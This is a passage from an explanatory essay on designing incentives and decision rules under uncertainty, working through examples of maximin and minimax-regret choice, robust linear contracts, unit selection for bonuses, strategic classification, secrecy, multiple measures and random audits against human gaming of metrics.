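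If this holds, we can learn from the records how people in general will do after a change, but not who will do well. Suppose that 60% of people who practise regularly pass the coding test, and that an applicant who doesn't practise scored at the 20th percentile of people like her. If people keep their rank when they start practising, she will be at the 20th percentile of those who practise, and she will fail. If ranks reshuffle completely between attempts, her chance of passing is 60%. The records are consistent with both cases, and with any chance between 0 and 60%.

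Plečko and colleagues describe the link between the two ranks with a single number, τ, which is 1 if people keep their rank and 0 if the new rank is independent of the old one. A designer with only ordinary records can try several values of τ and see how much the advice depends on it. To estimate τ, the designer needs *recourse data*, in which the same people appear before and after acting on the advice.

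An employer that tracks people who reapply will routinely collect recourse data, but only about rejected applicants who followed the advice. Plečko and colleagues can correct for this if the decision to follow the advice depends on recorded features. They leave aside the case where it depends on something unrecorded, such as determination. The stability condition can also fail. People often do better on a standardised test the second time because they know what to expect, and an employer that overlooked this would credit the advice with points that came from having sat the test before.

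## How can a designer choose a scheme when the effects are known only within bounds?

An employer that knows a reward's effect only within bounds still has to decide whether to offer it. Scheme A, the reward from the three-level example, changes the success rate by between −0.23 and +0.33. Scheme B costs the same and pays for a training course the company has used for years, so the employer knows its effect lies between +0.02 and +0.05. Any effect in A's range could occur together with any effect in B's. A is better in some of these cases and B in others, and more data of the same kind won't show which case is real.

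*Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) compares two criteria that don't require the designer to put probabilities on the cases. Under *maximin*, the designer picks the scheme whose worst possible result is best. A could lower the success rate by 0.23 and B raises it by at least 0.02, so the employer picks B.

Under *minimax regret*, the designer looks at how far each choice could fall short of the best choice it could have made.

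| Employer chooses | Worst case for that choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | A lowers success by 0.23, B would have raised it by 0.05 | 0.28 |
| B | B raises success by 0.02, A would have raised it by 0.33 | 0.31 |

The largest regret is smaller for A, so the employer picks A.

### What the criteria assume about the designer's aims

A designer who uses maximin considers only each scheme's worst case. That suits an insurer that has promised not to make its customers ill, but it means the decision would be the same whether A's possible gain were 0.33 or 33. Minimax regret treats a missed gain as being as bad as a loss of the same size. If an employer counted each unit of lost skill double, A's worst case would be valued at −0.46 and its largest regret would be 0.51, and the employer would choose B under either criterion.

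Manski prefers minimax regret because a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is. I find that persuasive for a company hiring engineers, but less so for a school that answers to each pupil's parents.

When the effects of two schemes can occur in any combination, the minimax-regret choice is the scheme whose range has the higher midpoint. Here that is A, with a midpoint of 0.05 compared with 0.035 for B. An employer that thought every value in each range equally likely would also choose A. The margin is thin, and the employer would switch to B if it could rule out gains from A above 0.29.

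The choice between A and B can also depend on a scheme that nobody picks. Suppose the employer adds a scheme C, whose effect lies anywhere between −0.6 and +0.5. Because choosing A or B could now mean missing C's possible gain, the largest regret rises to 0.73 for A and 0.48 for B. C's own largest regret is 0.93. The employer now picks B, which has the smallest of the three, although it has learned nothing new about A or B.

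An employer can reduce A's range to a single number by adding an assumption. If it assumes that a higher level of contributions never lowers the success rate of any starting group, A's effect is exactly zero and B is better. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises policy research for "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. He accepts the use of assumptions but argues that stronger ones make conclusions stronger and less credible. An employer that assumes A harms no group is choosing B because of that assumption.

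### Splitting people between schemes

The employer doesn't have to give everybody the same scheme. If it assigns a share δ of people to B at random and the rest to A, its regret is 0.31δ in B's worst case and 0.28(1 − δ) in A's. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which gives

δ = 0.28 / (0.31 + 0.28) ≈ 0.47.

With 47% of people in B, the largest regret is about 0.15, roughly half the largest regret under either scheme alone. Manski compares this with an investor who spreads money over several stocks. The random split is also a rule experiment, so the employer can use the results to revise the split next year. Because the split already makes sense for first-year applicants, none of them has to accept a worse deal for the sake of later applicants.

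Manski reports that people find the proposal controversial when it concerns human beings, because it seems to break the principle of treating equals equally. Everyone has the same chance of being assigned each scheme, but people end up with different ones. The calculation also assumes that one person's scheme doesn't affect another's result, an assumption that would fail if the two groups competed for the same training places.

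Small samples complicate the decision further. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) considers designers who choose in advance how they will act on the data. It proves that, in its setting, a maximin designer keeps the status quo regardless of the data, because any plan that sometimes adopts a new scheme would, in the worst case, sometimes adopt a harmful one. A designer who uses minimax regret can act on the evidence. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), the designer should follow the sign of an experiment's estimate when the doubt about whether the experiment applies is small compared with the sampling error. As that doubt grows, the designer should randomise more and, if it is large enough, decide as though there had been no experiment.

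The same reasoning can lead to a choice that nobody has tried. Drug trials typically test only one or two doses. Manski assumes that a higher dose works at least as well against the disease and causes at least as many side effects, which gives him bounds on the effects of the doses in between. A doctor who minimises the largest regret sometimes prescribes one of those untested doses. An employer might choose the size of a reward this way, but would need a different assumption, because skill can fall as the reward rises if a larger reward makes it worth writing a script.

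### A guarantee against actions nobody has thought of

The bounds so far came from missing data about effects. A designer may also not know about some of the hidden actions open to an agent, just as the teacher didn't know about the package of leaked questions. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, asks which contract gives the best guarantee when the designer knows only some of the agent's possible actions and can't put probabilities on the others. The designer judges each contract by its worst possible result, and the agent's pay can't go below zero.

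Suppose an employer pays a developer a quarter of the revenue from a product he builds. The employer knows of one way he could work, which brings in 1,600 on average and costs him effort worth 100. Working that way, he would net an average of 400 − 100 = 300. He may know other ways to work, but he will choose one only if it nets him at least 300 on average. His average pay must then also be at least 300, because the cost of effort can't be negative. The employer keeps three times what it pays him, so it gets at least 900 on average.

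In general, write V for what the developer would net from the work that the employer knows about. Then

employer's profit = ((1 − α)/α) × developer's pay ≥ ((1 − α)/α) × V.

| Developer's share | His net gain from the known work | Employer's guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 540 |
| 25% | 300 | 900 |
| 50% | 700 | 700 |

If the share is small, the developer gains little from the known work, so the employer can't count on earning much, but a large share gives away too much of the revenue. The best share is the square root of the ratio of the effort's cost to the revenue, here √(100/1,600), or a quarter.

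A bonus for hitting a target can do much worse. If the employer pays 400 for any product that brings in at least 800, the developer may find an effortless way to bring in exactly 800, which leaves the employer with 400. Carroll proves that no contract guarantees the employer more than the best fixed share does. The employer knows for certain only a minimum for the developer's gain, and a fixed share turns that into a minimum for the employer's own profit. Letting the developer choose from a menu of contracts doesn't improve the guarantee, although Carroll expects that drawing the contract at random could.

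The guarantee holds only if the employer wants what it pays for, which is true of revenue but not of contributions. An applicant paid per contribution is also sure to earn at least what she could net from practising, but she may earn it with a script that pads her record. The employer would then pay her in full and gain no skill. Because its profit is no longer a fixed multiple of her pay, her minimum earnings don't guarantee it a minimum profit. If any amount of padding might be possible, no contract that pays for contributions can guarantee the employer anything.

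Carroll notes that the model also doesn't suit cases where an agent might profit greatly from doing the wrong thing, such as stealing the output. And the worst case may be so unlikely that an employer would rather accept a weaker guarantee in return for a better result from the work it expects the agent to do.

### Choosing whom to offer an incentive

A designer may have settled on an incentive and still have to decide who should get the offer. Ang Li and Judea Pearl call this the *unit selection problem*. Suppose the employer offers trainees a £50 bonus for finishing a course, and each trainee who finishes is worth £150 to the company. There are four kinds of trainee:

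| How the trainee responds | Employer's gain from making the offer |
|---|---|
| Finishes only if offered the bonus | +£100 |
| Finishes either way | −£50 |
| Never finishes | £0 |
| Finishes only if *not* offered it | −£150 |

Trainees of the last kind might study for pleasure and resent being paid for it. An experiment can only put bounds on how many trainees are of each kind, just as it can only put bounds on how many people a reward helps or harms.

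For an employer that cares only about money, this doesn't matter. The average gain from an offer is £100 times the share who finish with the offer, minus £150 times the share who finish without it, and an experiment supplies both shares. Someone who finishes either way counts in both, which gives the £50 loss in the table.

The kinds matter once the employer minds putting people off for its own sake. Let it count a further £100 against the scheme for each trainee who would have finished without the offer but doesn't finish with it. The bounds on the number of people harmed then give a range for each group:

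| Group | Finish with offer | Finish without | Share put off | Gain per trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 60% | 10% | 0 to 10% | £35 to £45 |
| People with jobs | 65% | 30% | 0 to 30% | −£10 to £20 |
| Enthusiasts | 90% | 85% | 0 to 10% | −£47.50 to −£37.50 |

If an employer made the offer to the people most likely to finish, it would choose the enthusiasts and pay most of them for something they would have done anyway. The bounds leave the mix of the four kinds uncertain in every group, but they are enough to show that the employer should make the offer to students and not to enthusiasts, which leaves only the third group undecided.

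For people with jobs, the choice depends on the criterion. A maximin employer makes no offer, because it could lose £10. An employer that minimises the largest regret makes the offer, because it would otherwise risk missing a gain of £20. The employer's old records might help by tightening the bounds. If they showed that the bonus puts off at most 15% of people with jobs, the gain would be between £5 and £20, and the offer would be right on either criterion.

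### Steering effort when people are unsure of the rule

Agents can be uncertain too. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, study people who want to pass a threshold but may not know exactly how the designer computes the score, or how strongly one feature affects another. The designer considers some changes desirable and others not, which is different from distinguishing improvement from gaming. Tablets that lower cholesterol reduce the risk of heart disease, so they bring real improvement, but a doctor may still prefer that a patient eat better.

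Suppose an insurer gives a discount for a good combined score on blood pressure and cholesterol. A unit of effort on diet improves each by 0.6, while a unit of effort on tablets improves only one of them, by 1. If the score counts both equally, diet adds 1.2 and tablets add 1, so people can earn the discount with less effort through diet, even though the insurer never measures diet. If the score counts only blood pressure, diet adds 0.6 and blood pressure tablets add 1, so people will choose the tablets.

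Efthymiou and colleagues prove that when cost is proportional to effort and people know everything, a person needs to change only one feature, the one that adds most to the score per unit of cost, counting its effects on other features. When each further change to a feature is harder than the last, people spread their effort and put more into the features that add more. They call a person's effort *β-desirable* if the desirable part is at least a fraction β of the whole, with each measured as the square root of the sum of the squared efforts. If diet is the desirable part, someone who puts 3 units into diet and 4 into tablets has a total of √(3² + 4²) = 5 and a β of 3/5, or 0.6.

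Doubt about the rule changes what people do. In the simplest case, where the doubts about different features are unrelated, the effort a person puts into feature i is

eᵢ = λμᵢ / (k₁ + k₂σᵢ²).

Here μᵢ is how much she expects the feature to add to her score, and σᵢ² is the variance of that belief. The positive numbers λ, k₁ and k₂ are the same for all features. So people put less effort into a change when they are less sure that it will count, which helps the insurer if they doubt the tablets but hurts it if they doubt the diet.

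In a simulation based on heart disease, the score used only diabetes, blood fats, blood pressure and obesity, while the desirable changes were to alcohol, diet, exercise and smoking. When simulated patients were fairly sure how the score weighed the conditions, they still put most of their effort into these habits, because each habit improves several of the conditions. As they became less sure, they moved effort to treating the conditions directly, because a habit's effect on the score depends on the uncertain weights of all the conditions it improves. Beyond a certain level of uncertainty, no amount of effort could make them as confident of passing as they wanted to be.

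The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Efthymiou and colleagues used a survey that asked experts how far they agreed that each link was causal. They rescaled that agreement and treated it as the size of the effect, but experts can be certain that a link is causal even when its effect is very small.

### Secrecy

Designers often hide their rules to prevent gaming, and Podimata observes that people seldom know the full rule in practice. Manheim lists secrecy among the ways to stop people from manipulating a metric, along with randomising, using diverse measures and choosing the measure after the fact.

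Secrecy about the reward does not, on its own, discourage padding more than practice. In the earlier example where both count equally and are equally hard, an applicant who earns b per contribution practises b and pads b. If she thinks there is only an even chance that contributions count, she does half as much of each, as if the employer had halved the reward. Efthymiou and colleagues' result suggests that secrecy can have a worse effect than this if the desirable activity is the one whose payoff applicants find hardest to predict.

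So the employer should hide only what helps people game. It can publish the topics of its coding test and keep the questions secret. Applicants then know that learning the topics will help them, but they can't memorise the answers. Hiding the topics too would discourage applicants from learning them. Advice to rejected applicants reveals more about the scheme, but in Avasarala and colleagues' experiments it reduced the incentive to game when the model accounted for what the recommended changes cause.

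Manheim warns that secrecy makes a system look unfair and damages trust, and that the law may require openness. Secret rules also leak unevenly, so an applicant with a friend at the company may know what counts while others have to guess. Efthymiou and colleagues worry that groups with less information will be less able to respond.

### Several different measures

Adding measures makes gaming take more effort if each trick raises only one of them. That is why the student who could cheat on the test or copy homework chose to study when both counted. The teacher can get the same effect by tossing a coin after the work is done to decide which mark counts, provided the student cares about his average grade. An hour of studying adds 2 to whichever mark the teacher picks, while an hour of cheating adds 3 only half the time. If the student dislikes risk, the coin toss gives him even more reason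 to study.

The protection disappears when one trick raises every measure, such as the package containing both the test questions and the homework. Manheim recommends *pre-gaming*, which means imagining before the launch how people could beat the metric. This can reveal actions the designer had never considered, so the designer can plan for them, but it can't reveal them all.

Adding measures can also discourage improvement. Manheim writes that complicated metrics may motivate people less and burden everyone involved. If an employer asks for contributions, two courses, a portfolio and a talk, applicants may meet these requirements with time they would otherwise have spent practicing. Manheim also considers a weighted sum of several measures only a partial solution unless the designer has a clear causal model of what produces the outcome.

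### Random audits

An audit lowers the expected reward for gaming and can leave the reward for real effort unchanged. Suppose the applicant who finds practising and padding equally hard earns 1 point per contribution. Without audits, she practises 1 unit and pads 1 unit. If the employer checks a random fifth of contributions, she loses the point for each padded one it checks and receives a penalty worth 3 more. Each padded contribution then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points, so she cuts her padding to 0.2 units and still practises 1 unit. If the employer checked a quarter of contributions, she wouldn't pad at all.

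The employer can announce how many contributions it will check as long as it keeps secret which ones. Applicants need to know that audits happen, because audits deter only people who expect them.

Audits can also discourage real improvement when auditors make mistakes. If the auditors wrongly reject a tenth of the genuine contributions they check, each genuine contribution has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.08, and practice falls from 1 to 0.92. Heavier penalties deter more padding, but they also make these mistakes harm honest applicants more. Having to keep evidence discourages improvement too, and it is hardest on people with little spare time.

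Unlike secrecy, an audit also gives the employer information. Because the employer checks contributions at random, the share of padding in the sample is an estimate of the overall share. To learn how much skill the genuine contributions built, the employer would still have to spend some of its audit budget on testing applicants.
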